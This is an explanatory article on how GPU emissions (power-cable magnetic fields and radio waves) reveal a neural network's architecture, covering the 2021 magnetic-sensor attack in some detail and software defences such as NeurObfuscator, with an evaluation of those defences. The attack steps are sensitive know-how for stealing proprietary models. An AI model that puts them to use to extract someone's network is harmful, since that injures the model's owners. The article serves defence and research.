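# Software defences against GPU emissions that reveal a neural network's architecture

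## How a GPU's emissions reveal the network it runs

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip that carries out thousands of simple calculations at once, and most neural networks run on one. Its emissions are the physical by-products of computing that someone can measure from outside, such as power draw, magnetic fields, radio waves and heat. A GPU's power draw rises and falls with the work it does, and these changes produce magnetic fields and radio waves. Someone who records them can work out a good deal about the network without touching the machine's files or software. Security researchers call this kind of leak a side channel.

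A GPU's emissions most readily reveal the network's architecture, which consists of its layers, their types, order and connections, and each layer's hyperparameters. Hyperparameters are settings such as the number of channels or the size of the filters. The architecture does not include the weights, which are the numbers the network learned in training.

An owner can reduce the leak with metal shielding or a redesigned chip, while software defences leave the hardware unchanged. Some run other work on the GPU to hide the signal, and others change the network or its compiled code to make the signal misleading. Evaluating these defences requires some knowledge of where the signal comes from.

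Side-channel research began with cryptography in the 1990s, when Paul Kocher and colleagues recovered secret keys from the power consumption and running time of chips. In 2019, Batina and colleagues recovered both the architecture and the weights of a simple neural network on a microcontroller. GPUs are harder targets because so many calculations overlap. In *On Reverse Engineering Neural Network Implementation on GPU*, Chmielewski and Weissbart (2021) recovered the number of layers and neurons and the types of activation function from a network on the Jetson Nano, a small board with a 128-core GPU. In *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?*, Maia, Xiao and colleagues (2021) recovered much more from full-size desktop GPUs, using a sensor that cost three dollars.

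### Why owners keep architectures secret

Good architectures take a lot of searching and tuning, and companies treat them as intellectual property. Some charge for every query to a network they host. A thief who recovers the design can train a copy and stop paying. Chmielewski and Weissbart point out that the thief can also sell a similar service for much less than it cost to develop the original.

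The second worry is the transfer attack, in which the attacker trains a surrogate (a copy built on the recovered architecture) and alters inputs until the surrogate gets them wrong. Many of those inputs also fool the original network, which might be a spam filter or a car's vision system. Xiao, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Peering Inside the Black-Box*, add that a close surrogate makes it easier to tell whether a particular person's record was in the training data. They also describe the architecture as a prerequisite for extracting the weights, which would give the attacker the complete network.

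Horváth, Chmielewski and colleagues (2024) note in *CNN architecture extraction on edge GPU* that developers often pick a published architecture because it is cheaper than inventing one. The attacker then only has to find out which one they used.

### From kernels to steps in a trace

A network is a sequence of operations. In an image classifier these might be a convolution (which slides small filters across the picture), a normalisation, an activation function such as ReLU (which sets negative numbers to zero), then pooling (which shrinks the result), repeated many times. Frameworks such as PyTorch usually launch a separate program, called a kernel, on the GPU for each operation. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *MPK* that most systems still work this way, with hundreds to thousands of kernels for each inference (one run of the trained network).

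By default the GPU will not start a kernel until every part of the one before it has finished, since the new kernel may need any of the results. This costs time. Spector, Juravsky and colleagues (2025), in *Look Ma, No Bubbles! Designing a Low-Latency Megakernel for Llama-1B*, worked out where the time goes for a small language model that needs about a hundred kernels per pass:

- Stragglers. A kernel splits its work into blocks, which the GPU deals out to its processors. With 512 blocks and 148 processors, three full rounds leave 68 blocks for the fourth, and 80 processors stand idle until those finish.
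- Launching. Starting an almost empty kernel on an H100 took about 2.1 microseconds, or 1.3 with CUDA graphs, NVIDIA's facility for recording a series of launches and replaying it.
- Loading. The new kernel has to fetch weights and inputs from memory before it can compute anything.

If all this adds up to 5 microseconds per kernel, which they call optimistic, then 112 kernels lose 560 microseconds in a pass whose useful work takes about 740. That is close to a worst case, because a small model answering one user has very short kernels. But the gaps are general. NVIDIA, in its own introduction to CUDA graphs, shows a timeline with large idle gaps between short kernels and attributes them to launch overheads on the CPU and the GPU. (Cheng, Spector and their colleagues both get rid of the gaps by merging the whole network into one giant kernel, for speed and not for secrecy.)

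When a GPU runs a kernel, its transistors switch and draw current through the power cable. This current produces a magnetic field proportional to its strength. The field near the cable stays at some level while a kernel runs and drops while the GPU waits for the next one. A recording of the field over time, called a trace, shows a row of plateaus with sharp notches between them. Maia and colleagues print a trace from a convolutional network in which the sensor's output moves between about 2.5 and 5 volts over some 25 milliseconds, and a reader can pick out the convolutions, normalisations and activations by eye.

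The notches mark where one operation ends and the next begins. The height and length of each plateau depend on several things.

Different types of layer run different kernels, each with its own mix of arithmetic and memory traffic, so they draw different amounts of power. A convolution does more arithmetic and runs longer than a ReLU, which processes each number only once.

**Layer size.** A layer needs more multiplications when it has more channels or processes a larger image. *On the Partitioning of GPU Power among Multi-Instances* (2025) reports that power rises with the size of the matrices a GPU works on and then levels off, probably because the chip reaches a limit on computing, memory or power. Past that point, extra work mainly keeps power high for longer.

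**Batch size** is the number of inputs that the network processes together. A bigger batch strengthens the signal by keeping more of the GPU's cores busy. Once every core is working, increasing the batch size further only lengthens the run. For networks that classify full-size photographs, Maia and colleagues found that batches of roughly 64 to 96 gave a clear trace with their sensor. With a single image, the GPU may never settle at a steady level.

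**Input values** matter much less, at least for recovering the architecture. Maia and colleagues observed that their signal depended on the kind of operation and not on the numbers in it, and they checked this with two frameworks and several GPU models. This does not hold for GPU power in general. In *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power*, Bhalachandra, Austin and colleagues (2022) ran matrix multiplications of the same size on an A100 and saw power vary by up to 67% with the values in the matrices. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) notes that the 67% came from comparing random matrices with constant ones, and that the random case ran only about 4% slower. It also cites Gregersen and colleagues (2024), who found power differences approaching 40% while the average running time stayed the same to the microsecond.

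So values can shift the height of a plateau, but they hardly change its length and do not change the order in which plateaus arrive, which is most of what an attacker needs to recover the architecture. Ordinary photographs passing through a trained network also presumably differ from one another far less than random numbers differ from a constant. Emissions can still leak data, though. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) uses the electromagnetic emissions of a language model's last layer to recover the text it produces. Hiding the architecture would not by itself stop this attack.

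### Near field and far field

The magnetic field around a power cable fades roughly with the square of the distance, so the sensor has to sit within millimetres of the cable, but at that range the attacker gets a clean signal. This is called near-field capture, and it also includes holding a probe just above the chip. Horváth and colleagues used such a probe on a Jetson Nano to tell apart 15 well-known architectures. Three versions of the DenseNet family gave traces of nearly the same shape and could be told apart only by running time.

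GPUs also emit radio waves, which do travel. Xiao and colleagues trace them to parts that oscillate all the time, such as voltage regulators and memory clocks. The network's memory accesses then raise and lower the strength of these waves, much as a voice does to the carrier wave of an AM radio station. In simplified form the received signal is a product:

$$s_{\text{EM}}(t) = s_{\text{carrier}}(t)\cdot s_{\text{DNN}}(t)$$

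Here $s_{\text{carrier}}$ is the steady oscillation and $s_{\text{DNN}}$ is the stepped pattern of the network's activity. Removing the carrier leaves a noisier trace with the same kind of plateaus. This method, called far-field capture, works from several metres away.

The difference between the power-cable signal and the radio signal matters for defences in two ways. First, a locked server room keeps a sensor off the cable, but a receiver can pick up the radio signal from the corridor. Second, the cable carries the GPU's total current, while the radio signal largely tracks memory traffic, so a defence that flattens the cable signal will not necessarily flatten the radio signal.

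### The magnetic-sensor attack of 2021

Maia and colleagues assumed a fairly weak attacker. This person cannot run code on the victim's machine and never sees the network's outputs. They can place a sensor by the GPU's power cable, submit one batch of inputs of known size, and practise beforehand on a GPU of the same model. (The abstract of the 2021 version lists only the input dimensions as known. For the version published at the USENIX Security conference in 2022, Maia and colleagues added the batch size. The body of the earlier paper explains the difference: the layer sequence comes out without the batch size, the hyperparameters do not.)

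The sensor, a Texas Instruments DRV425 magnetic sensor, took 47,000 readings a second, or one every 21 microseconds. A launch gap of 2 microseconds on its own would usually fall between readings, so the notches in the traces, which came from older cards running large batches, presumably also include the slower stragglers and loading. The sampling rate also explains why the attack made mistakes mainly on very short operations.

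To prepare, the team ran 500 practice networks, with 70,933 operations in all, on their own GPU. Some were random and others were variants of two standard families, VGG and ResNet. For each run, the team recorded the trace and used the framework's profiler to label which operation was running at each moment. The sensor and the profiler kept separate clocks, so the team put a short burst of heavy computing before each run and used the spike it produced in both records to align them.

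The attack had two stages. First, a recurrent neural network processed the trace in windows of 128 samples and assigned an operation to every sample. The windows provided context, which helps because some operations nearly always follow others. A clean-up pass then merged neighbouring fragments and removed impossible sequences of operations.

Second, a set of small networks, one for each pairing of layer type and hyperparameter, estimated the settings of every layer from the height and duration of its plateau and of the plateau after it. These guesses were rough, and they did not have to agree with each other. But a working network has to fit together, because each layer must accept what the previous one puts out. For a convolution the output width follows from the other settings:

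$$s_{\text{out}} = \left\lfloor \frac{s_{\text{in}} + 2\beta - \gamma(k-1) - 1}{\alpha} + 1 \right\rfloor$$

where $k$ is the filter width, $\alpha$ the stride (how far the filter moves each time), $\beta$ the padding around the edge and $\gamma$ the spacing between the filter's elements. An image 224 pixels wide, with a filter of width 7, stride 2, padding 3 and spacing 1, must come out 112 wide. If the small network for the next layer guesses an input of 109, something has to give. Maia and colleagues let an integer-programming solver find the whole-number settings that satisfied all such constraints and stayed closest, in squared error, to the initial guesses. The attack therefore leans on the assumption that every operation in the trace belongs to one consistent chain.

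The recovered sequence of operations matched exactly for 40 of the 64 test networks, none of which were in the training set. The average normalised edit distance, a measure of how many corrections the sequence needs, was 0.118. Hyperparameter estimates for 1,804 convolutional layers were 96 to 97% accurate. On an Nvidia Titan V, the classifier labelled 96.8% of individual samples correctly, but it was much more accurate on convolutions than on rarer and lighter operations such as average pooling or the sigmoid activation.

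Knowing the exact GPU model also mattered. An attack trained on one GTX 1080 was 94.5% accurate against another. When the attack was trained only on other GPU models, accuracy ranged from 61.3% to 93.9%, depending on how similar those GPUs were to the target.

The attack assumed that layers follow one another in a line, and even without a defence it could not handle networks with intricate branches.

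The team then tested transfer attacks. They recovered the architectures of six image classifiers from traces on four GPUs, trained a surrogate with each recovered architecture, and made 5,000 attempts to fool the original classifiers with slightly altered pictures. For comparison, they repeated the test with surrogates that had either the true architecture or that of one of the other five classifiers.

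| Original network | Success with recovered architecture, over four GPUs (%) | With true architecture (%) | With best wrong architecture (%) | With worst wrong architecture (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 97.9–98.6 | 97.7 | 97.2 (ResNet-34) | 10.1 (AlexNet) |
| ResNet-34 | 90.9–93.7 | 92.5 | 90.7 (ResNet-18) | 9.6 (AlexNet) |
| ResNet-101 | 84.5–91.3 | 93.0 | 82.3 (ResNet-34) | 10.2 (AlexNet) |
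| VGG-11 | 61.9–64.7 | 60.2 | 54.0 (ResNet-101) | 11.6 (AlexNet) |
| VGG-16 | 55.2–77.4 | 74.3 | 86.6 (ResNet-18) | 10.4 (AlexNet) |
| AlexNet | 56.8–68.4 | 62.7 | 40.0 (VGG-11) | 29.6 (VGG-16) |

The main result was that surrogates with the recovered architectures did about as well as surrogates with the true ones. But some surrogates with other architectures also did well, as the columns on the right show. Against VGG-16, a ResNet surrogate beat one with VGG-16's own architecture, and against ResNet-18, a ResNet-34 surrogate did almost as well as a ResNet-18 one. Knowing the architecture seems to help the attacker mostly by preventing a bad guess. For an owner who mainly fears transfer attacks, a defence therefore has to lead the attacker to an architecture very different from the true one, because a similar one may protect very little.

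### Counting the errors

To compare attacks and defences, researchers need a number for how wrong a recovered architecture is. The usual one is the layer error rate, or LER:

$$\text{LER} = \frac{ED(L, L^*)}{|L^*|}$$

$L$ is the recovered sequence of layers, $L^*$ is the true one and $|L^*|$ is its length. $ED$ is the edit distance, which *DNN-Alias* (2023) defines as the smallest number of insertions, substitutions and deletions that turn one sequence into the other. *Neural Network Model Extraction Attacks in Edge Devices by Hearing Architectural Hints* (2019) borrowed LER from speech recognition. Its attack, an early one, had an average LER of about 0.08. A lower LER means the attack recovered the layers more accurately, so defenders try to raise it.

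Take a network with eight layers, counting each operation as a layer:

convolution, normalisation, ReLU, pooling, convolution, normalisation, ReLU, fully connected.

Suppose the attacker recovers:

convolution, ReLU, pooling, convolution, normalisation, sigmoid, fully connected.

Two edits correct the recovered sequence: inserting the missing normalisation after the first convolution and replacing the sigmoid with a ReLU. The LER is therefore 2/8, or 0.25. The LER can also exceed 1. If a defence adds so many decoy operations that the attacker recovers 20 layers, at least 12 deletions are necessary and the LER is at least 12/8, or 1.5.

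The normalised edit distance that Maia and colleagues report is the same quantity, so their average of 0.118 means roughly 12 edits for every 100 operations. The attack worked perfectly on 40 of the 64 networks, which scored exactly zero. This implies an average of about 0.31 for the other 24, or roughly 31 edits for every 100 operations.

LER also ignores hyperparameters, so an attacker who gets every layer type right and every size wrong still gets a perfect score of zero. It gives a missing normalisation the same weight as a missing convolution. It doesn't directly measure how useful the recovered architecture is to an attacker. Mistaking ResNet-18 for ResNet-34 involves many edits, yet in the table above it weakens the transfer attack by less than two percentage points.

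### Three questions to put to a defence

An attacker might measure the current in a cable, a radio signal through a wall, or the activity counters that a program on the same machine can read. *SoK*, a 2024 survey of physical attacks by Horváth, Lauret and colleagues, found that the attacks depend heavily on the platform and make different assumptions about the attacker. The richness of the data also matters. In the tests for *NeurObfuscator* (2021), a predictor given timing, memory and cache activity recovered layer sequences very well, while one given only timing did comparatively poorly. Raising the LER against one kind of trace is therefore not evidence that a defence works against another.

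Maia and colleagues sketched some defences, but the attacker in their study did not try to get round them. A determined attacker would, and is called an adaptive attacker. Anyone with the right GPU and a copy of the defence can apply it to thousands of practice networks, record the traces, and train a model on them with the true architectures as labels. *NeuroUnlock* (2022) used a similar method against obfuscation, which changes a network or its code so that the trace differs but the outputs stay the same. Its model learned to translate an obfuscated layer sequence back into the original. An LER measured only against an attacker who has not trained on the defence is best read as an upper limit on the protection.

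Many defences add work to every query, which can increase both response time and energy use. *NeurObfuscator* sets a latency budget, which is the extra inference time the owner accepts, as a fraction of the original time. If a service's GPUs are already fully used, a 10% budget means it needs roughly a tenth more GPUs to handle the same traffic. Energy use needs to be measured separately, because background work can run when the GPU would otherwise be idle, which raises the electricity bill but may barely delay the answers.

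## Rewriting the network and its compiled code: NeurObfuscator, 2021

Maia and colleagues only sketched defences. In the same year Jingtao Li and four colleagues, at Arizona State University and Shanghai Jiao Tong University, built one called *NeurObfuscator* and released its code. It rewrites a trained network so that an attacker who reads the network's trace recovers the wrong architecture. The rewritten network runs on the same GPU and gives the same answers, a little more slowly.

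A network usually begins as a Python script. A compiler turns the script into a graph of operations, simplifies the graph, and generates GPU code from the result. Li and colleagues used TVM, an open-source compiler for neural networks. Six of their eight changes alter the script. Of the other two, selective fusion alters how TVM simplifies the graph, and schedule modification alters the GPU code.

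### Eight changes that keep the output the same

Most of the changes come from research on growing networks. Chen, Goodfellow and Shlens (2015), in *Net2Net*, wanted to enlarge a trained network without starting its training again. They looked for a bigger network $g$, with new weights $\theta'$, that computes the same function as the old one:

$$f(x;\theta) = g(x;\theta') \quad \text{for every input } x$$

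*EENA* (Zhu, An and colleagues, 2019) used more changes of this kind to search automatically for accurate architectures. A defender has the simpler aim of making the new network leave a different trace.

The algebra mostly follows from how a convolution works. With $c$ input channels and $j$ output channels, it has one small filter for every pair of them, and each output channel is a sum:

$$Y_m = \sum_{d=1}^{c} W_{d,m} * X_d$$

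Here $X_d$ is input channel $d$, $W_{d,m}$ is the filter that connects it to output channel $m$, and $*$ means sliding the filter across the channel.

Branching replaces one convolution with two or four smaller ones. No output channel depends on another, so one convolution can compute the first half of them and a second convolution the rest, after which the tool joins the results. It can also divide the input channels, because two partial sums add up to the whole:

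$$Y_m = \sum_{d=1}^{c/2} W_{d,m} * X_d \;+ \sum_{d=c/2+1}^{c} W_{d,m} * X_d$$

In that version, the addition has to come before the activation function. If the partial sums are 3 and −2, applying ReLU to their total gives 1, but applying it to each one first gives 3 + 0 = 3.

Deepening inserts an extra convolution $U$ that passes its input through unchanged. Writing $\varphi$ for the activation function, the requirement is

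$$\varphi(U * \varphi(W * X)) = \varphi(W * X)$$

The filter that does this has a single 1 at its centre, and only where the input and output channel are the same:

$$U_{a,b,d,m} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a = b = \frac{k+1}{2} \text{ and } d = m \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the row and column, counted from 1, in a filter of odd width $k$, and $d$ and $m$ are the input and output channels. *NeurObfuscator* swaps the 0 and the 1 in its printed equation, while Zhu and colleagues print them correctly. Code written from the misprinted equation would change the channels' values. With 1×1 filters and three channels holding 5, 2 and 0, the correct filter returns 5, 2 and 0, but the misprinted one returns 2, 5 and 7.

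Deepening also needs an activation function that has no further effect when applied a second time. ReLU qualifies because its outputs are never negative, and it leaves non-negative numbers unchanged. *Towards a More Complete Theory of Function Preserving Transforms* (2024) points out that sigmoid and tanh do not qualify. Normalisation fails for a similar reason, so the tool puts the new layer before the normalisation step. Chen and colleagues cancelled the effect of a second normalisation by setting its scale and offset, but that requires running training data through the network first.

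Skipping adds a convolution whose filters contain only zeros. It applies this convolution to the layer's output $X$ and adds the resulting zeros to $X$, which leaves the output unchanged: $X + 0 * X = X$.

Widening gives a layer extra channels that duplicate existing ones. The next layer would then count those channels twice, so the tool divides its weights by the number of copies. In the notation of Chen and colleagues, if new channel $j$ copies original channel $g(j)$, and $n_{g(j)}$ channels now hold that same value,

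$$U^{(i)}_{k,j} = W^{(i)}_{k,g(j)}, \qquad U^{(i+1)}_{j,h} = \frac{W^{(i+1)}_{g(j),h}}{n_{g(j)}}$$

A channel with the value 6 that feeds the next layer through a weight of 0.5 contributes 3. After duplication, two channels with the value 6 and weights of 0.25 contribute 1.5 each. Widening a 64-channel layer by a quarter duplicates 16 channels, for a total of 80. Zhu and colleagues multiplied the divided weights by small random factors so that the copies would diverge in further training. A defender who has finished training can omit these factors.

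Filter widening, which Li and colleagues call kernel widening, surrounds each filter with a ring of zeros and pads the image by the same amount. A 1×1 filter becomes a 3×3 filter and needs nine times as many multiplications, but the added ones are all by zero and don't change the output. Zhu and colleagues had discarded this change as ineffective for finding better networks, but NeurObfuscator needs it only to disguise the network.

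Adding zeros is even simpler: the tool creates a block of zeros the size of the layer's output and adds it, once or several times. TVM merges these additions into the layer's own kernel, so the trace shows no new step. The kernel just reads more memory, which can throw off an attacker's estimate of the layer's size. (Compilers exist to remove work like this. TVM's optional optimisations include calculating constant expressions in advance, so an owner has to check that the compiler hasn't removed the disguise.)

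By default, TVM merges as many light operations as it can, such as a normalisation and a ReLU, into the kernel of the preceding convolution. Selective fusion allows only $N$ of them to merge, so with $N = 0$ each operation keeps its own kernel. The calculations and their order stay the same, but the GPU writes the intermediate results to memory and reads them back.

Schedule modification changes how a kernel divides its work into tiles, the blocks that the GPU's processors handle separately. TVM's tuner tries many divisions and keeps the fastest. Li and colleagues ran the tuner for 200, 400 and 800 trials to see whether the schedules would vary, but the result was the same each time, so they altered the tuner's chosen schedule directly. In one convolution, the tuner had divided part of the work as 4 × 8 × 4. They forced the first factor to 1 and rebalanced the others to get 1 × 8 × 16, which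 covers the same work because the product is still 128. One schedule altered this way changed the trace with little overhead, but another greatly increased memory reads and running time.

### One layer split in two

For example, a convolution with 3×3 filters might turn 64 channels into 128 on an image 112 pixels wide and high. It has 3 × 3 × 64 × 128 = 73,728 weights. Branching by output channel replaces it with two convolutions that each turn 64 channels into 64 and have 36,864 weights. The figures below assume that each operation is one kernel and reads everything it needs from memory once.

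| | One convolution | Two convolutions, then joining |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 73,728 | 73,728 |
| Multiplications | 925 million | 925 million |
| Numbers the convolutions read | 876,544 | 1,679,360 |
| Numbers read to join the halves | none | 1,605,632 |
| Kernel launches | 1 | 3 |

The two halves split the weights and arithmetic evenly. Memory traffic grows because each half needs all 64 input channels, or 802,816 numbers, so the GPU reads the input twice. To join the halves, the GPU then reads the whole output and writes it again. A real GPU would have somewhat less memory traffic than the table shows, since its cache can serve part of the second read and a compiler may be able to write both halves directly into the final output.

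The additional launches add little time by themselves. In NVIDIA's *Getting Started with CUDA Graphs*, a kernel that computes for 2.9 microseconds on a V100 takes 3.8 microseconds in a continuous series, so two more launches might add about 2 microseconds. They have a larger effect on the attacker, who sees two shorter convolutions with half the output channels, followed by a stretch of pure memory traffic.

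### From a costly layer to a cheap network

Li and colleagues measured each sequence-altering change on single convolutions of various sizes:

| Change | Added operations | Extra time for that layer |
|---|---|---|
| Branching in two, by output channel | 1 convolution, 1 joining step | 21–27% |
| Branching in four, by output channel | 3 convolutions, 1 joining step | 38–49% |
| Selective fusion, $N = 0$ | 1 normalisation, 1 ReLU | 14–15% |
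| Deepening, with 1×1 filters | 1 convolution | 39–89% |
| Skipping | 1 convolution | 70–130% |

Skipping can more than double a layer's time because the added convolution takes in and produces as many channels as the original layer outputs. For the 64-to-128 layer, a 3×3 skipping convolution would go from 128 channels to 128 and need 147,456 weights, twice as many as the original layer. A 1×1 deepening layer would need only 16,384 weights and less than a quarter of the original layer's arithmetic, so a slowdown of 39 to 89% probably comes mostly from moving 128 channels in and out of memory.

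The tool can still keep the whole network's slowdown to 2% by leaving most layers alone and changing mainly those that take little time. Splitting a layer that accounts for 1% of the running time adds 0.21% to 0.27% to the total. Within a 2% slowdown, the tool can therefore split layers that together make up about 8% of the running time, or apply selective fusion to layers that make up about 14%.

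There are too many possible combinations of settings to search by hand. Each layer has five branching options (no branching, or a split into two or four parts by input or by output), two options each for deepening and skipping, and at least two for fusion. That makes at least 40 combinations per layer and more than $10^{28}$ for a network with 18 layers. Li and colleagues therefore used a genetic algorithm, which improves a pool of candidates by combining and randomly altering the better ones. Each candidate is a list of settings for every layer.

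1. The tool starts with 16 random candidates, builds each network and profiles it.
2. Simulated attackers try to recover the layers from each trace, and the candidate gets a fitness score.
3. The better half become parents. The tool cuts two parents' lists at a random point and swaps the ends to make offspring.
4. It adds random noise to the offspring's settings and rounds them to permitted values. The noise halves every four generations.
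5. The lower-scoring half of the enlarged pool drops out, and the cycle repeats.

The score usually settled after about 20 generations. Its formula is

$$R = \frac{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \text{LER}_i}{\epsilon + \left(\frac{T-(1+B)T^*}{T^*}\right)^2}$$

The top line is the average LER over $N$ simulated attackers ($N$ is not the fusion limit here). $T$ is the candidate's running time, $T^*$ is the original running time, and $B$ is the latency budget, for example 0.02. The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero.

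This formula penalises any distance from the target time, in either direction, so it does not quite enforce a budget. Suppose the original network takes 10 milliseconds, the budget is a 2% slowdown and $\epsilon$ is 0.001. A candidate with an LER of 2 that takes exactly 10.2 milliseconds scores 2,000. One with the same LER and no slowdown scores only 1,429, although any owner would prefer it. A candidate with an LER of 4 that takes 10.5 milliseconds scores highest, at 2,105, even though its 5% slowdown is two and a half times the budget. A smaller $\epsilon$ would keep the search closer to the target, but the search would still favour using the whole budget.

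### A disguised ResNet-18 and a disguised layer

The simulated attackers were recurrent neural networks like the one in *Neural Network Model Extraction Attacks in Edge Devices by Hearing Architectural Hints*. Li and colleagues trained these predictors on random networks, 6,000 for the small pictures of the CIFAR-10 dataset and 6,000 for the full-size photographs of ImageNet. Some predictors received only the duration of each kernel, others also received its memory traffic, and the rest received both plus cache activity. Li and colleagues used five sizes of predictor for each of these three sets of measurements, which made 15 predictors per dataset.

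In the best-known result, ResNet-18 reached an LER of 2.44 with 2% more latency. That is 44 edits on a true sequence of 18 layers (44/18 = 2.44). The number of edits can't exceed the length of the longer sequence, so the attacker must have recovered at least 44 layers, more than twice the true number. Branching and selective fusion raised the LER more than deepening and skipping did at the same latency budget, and combining the changes raised it more than any single change. Larger budgets helped progressively less, because the search had already used the changes that added the least latency.

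An LER of 2.44 is not directly comparable with the figures for attacks in the previous section. Li and colleagues labelled only the heavy operations (convolutions, fully connected layers, max-pooling and the final softmax), because TVM normally merges the rest into them. *Hearing Architectural Hints* also counts normalisations and ReLUs. Li and colleagues therefore divide by fewer layers, so each error raises their LER more.

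For hyperparameters, *NeurObfuscator* introduces the dimension error rate, or DER. If a convolution really has $c^*$ input and $j^*$ output channels and the attacker estimates $c$ and $j$,

$$\text{DER} = \frac{|c-c^*|}{c^*} + \frac{|j-j^*|}{j^*}$$

The test layer was a 3×3 convolution from 64 to 128 channels in VGG-19. With 2% more time for that layer, the attacker read it as 207 to 93. The DER is

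$$\frac{|207-64|}{64} + \frac{|93-128|}{128} = \frac{143}{64} + \frac{35}{128} \approx 2.23 + 0.27 \approx 2.51$$

Nearly all of it comes from the input channels. Underestimating a number can add at most 1 to the DER, while overestimating can add any amount, so the search is rewarded for making layers look too big.

| Extra time allowed for the layer | Channels the attacker recovered | DER |
|---|---|---|
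| 1% | 177 to 91 | 2.05 |
| 2% | 207 to 93 | 2.51 |
| 5% | 225 to 92 | 2.80 |
| 10% | 176 to 319 | 3.24 |
| 20% | 141 to 413 | 3.43 |

Schedule modification was the most effective single change here. In a hundred random tries, three schedules raised the DER above 1 while slowing the layer by only about 1%. Widening the preceding layer by a quarter gave a DER of 1.20 and added 4% to the running time. Enlarging that layer's filters to 5×5 gave a DER of 0.88 and added 5% to the running time.

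These results cover one layer at a time, but an attacker can also compare neighbouring layers. The next layer in VGG-19 must accept 128 channels, so an attacker who reads that layer correctly knows that 93 is wrong. Li and colleagues' attacker used only a weak form of this check, estimating the 64 twice, as the output of one layer and the input of the next, and averaging the answers. The solver that Maia and colleagues used would look for sizes that fit the whole chain, so disguising a single layer would presumably be less likely to produce a wrong answer. An attacker might also suspect 207 because it is an unusual number of channels.

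### Whether the disguise would work against a sensor

Li and colleagues collected all the traces with Nsight Compute, NVIDIA's profiler, not from physical emissions. According to NVIDIA's *Profiling Guide*, the hardware can record only a limited number of counters at once, so the profiler may run the same kernel several times, restoring the memory the kernel wrote to before each repeat. This gives exact measurements for each kernel, already separated from those of its neighbours. Li and colleagues chose this as the worst case, reasoning that a real attacker's data would be noisier.

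That reasoning holds for noise, but an emission also contains information that the profiler's counters lack. *NeurObfuscator* groups electromagnetic leakage with timing, the weakest of its three kinds of attack, because the leakage reveals how long each operation takes. Maia and colleagues' attack also used the height of each plateau.

The height of the signal could be a serious problem for changes that work by multiplying zeros. A skipping layer's filters are all zeros, and a deepening layer's are nearly all zeros. Bhalachandra and colleagues showed in tests that values alone can change a GPU's power draw. A convolution full of zeros may take as long as a real one and read as much memory, yet draw noticeably less power. If so, an attacker with a sensor could pick out the fake layers that look real in a profiler's output.

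Selective fusion makes normalisations and ReLUs run as separate steps again, and the attack of Maia and colleagues was trained to recognise those steps. Selective fusion might therefore make a TVM-compiled network's architecture easier for that attack to recover.

The ResNet-18 test also resembles an emission attack less than the paper's classification suggests. On ImageNet, Li and colleagues scored the defence with only three predictors, all of which used memory and cache activity as well as timing. They left out the timing-only predictors because they performed poorly even on unprotected networks, with LERs of 0.18 to 0.30. (On CIFAR-10 they averaged over all 15 predictors, including five that used only timing.) A change that alters the cache-counter readings can confuse a predictor that relies on them without affecting one that uses only timing.

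The biggest reservation is that all the predictors were trained on unprotected networks, which probably accounts for much of the LER. If ResNet-18's 18 layers took equal time, a 2% time budget would allow selective fusion on two or three of them, adding perhaps five kernels. The recovered sequence had at least 26 layers too many. Some layers certainly take less time than average, but it is hard to fit that many real additions into 2%. More likely, a few unfamiliar kernels led the predictors to misread many ordinary ones, and an adaptive attacker could remove that weakness by training the predictors on protected networks.

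The search makes the problem worse because it keeps the candidates that cause the most errors in a particular set of predictors, and the final LER is measured on those same predictors. The LER can therefore overstate how well the obfuscation works against other predictors. Predictors that played no part in the search would give a fairer figure.

The 2% may also be an underestimate, because the profiler times each kernel separately and so probably leaves out the gaps between kernels. On a network that finishes in one millisecond, 20 extra kernels with gaps of 0.9 microseconds would add another 1.8%. When *NeuroUnlock* tested the tool on four small CIFAR-10 networks, latency rose by 37% on average, with an LER of about 0.64.

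A high LER does not show how much worse the attacker's copy will be. Two convolutions from 64 to 64 channels, with their outputs concatenated, can compute anything that one convolution from 64 to 128 can. An attacker who recovers this branched version perfectly has an LER above zero but an architecture as capable as the original. The disguise protects the owner only if the extra layers make the copy hard to train or cause the attacker to misread other layers. Li and colleagues left the training of surrogates to future work. In *NeuroUnlock*, a later paper, a surrogate based on a disguised VGG-11 did no better than guessing.

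## Small batches, unfamiliar software and unused branches, 2021 to 2026

*NeurObfuscator* involves a modified compiler and a long search. Maia and colleagues had suggested simpler measures: running the network on small batches, running it on software the attacker has never seen, or adding operations whose results are never used. The evidence for these measures is limited. Maia and colleagues tested only the added operations, reporting the outcome without figures, and supported the other two measures by argument alone. Their attacker also did not try to get round a defence, so most of the evidence on how well these measures withstand attack comes from later work, much of it with other aims.

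### Small batches

In the 2021 attack, the attacker submitted the query and could choose its batch size. An owner can restrict queries to small batches, such as one image at a time. This lowers the plateaus in the trace because fewer of the GPU's cores are busy.

Smaller batches also make each operation shorter. In *Optimizing video analytics inference pipelines* (2025), a network that detects objects in video took about 6.6 milliseconds to process a single frame and about 32 milliseconds to process a batch of 16, or 2 milliseconds per frame. A sensor that takes a reading every 21 microseconds, like the one in the 2021 attack, would get about 310 readings from the single frame and 1,500 from the batch. If the network had 100 operations of equal length, the sensor would get about three readings per operation from the single frame and 15 from the batch. Maia and colleagues expected that with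 a single image the signal would never settle at a steady level, making their sensor useless.

This reasoning depends on the network. De Lasa, Mofayezi and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Multi-Client Inference Techniques for Vision-Language-Action Models*, measured three networks that control robots from camera images and written instructions. In the stage that plans the robot's movements, kernels lasted about 6 microseconds, so the 2021 sensor would take one reading for every three or four kernels. The language stage, by contrast, processes 700 to 1,000 tokens (small pieces of text or image) even for a single robot, and its longest kernels already made heavy use of the GPU's arithmetic units at a batch size of one. An owner whose users send long texts or large photographs would therefore have to limit input size as well as batch size, which changes what the service can do.

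The movement stage spends most of its time loading weights from memory, which the GPU has to do whether it serves one robot or four. On an H100, a batch of four took only 15 to 33% longer than a batch of one. On an RTX 4090, the stage's power generally stayed about the same as the batch grew, although it rose by about half in one of the three networks. Where power and time both stay nearly constant, reducing the batch size hardly changes the trace.

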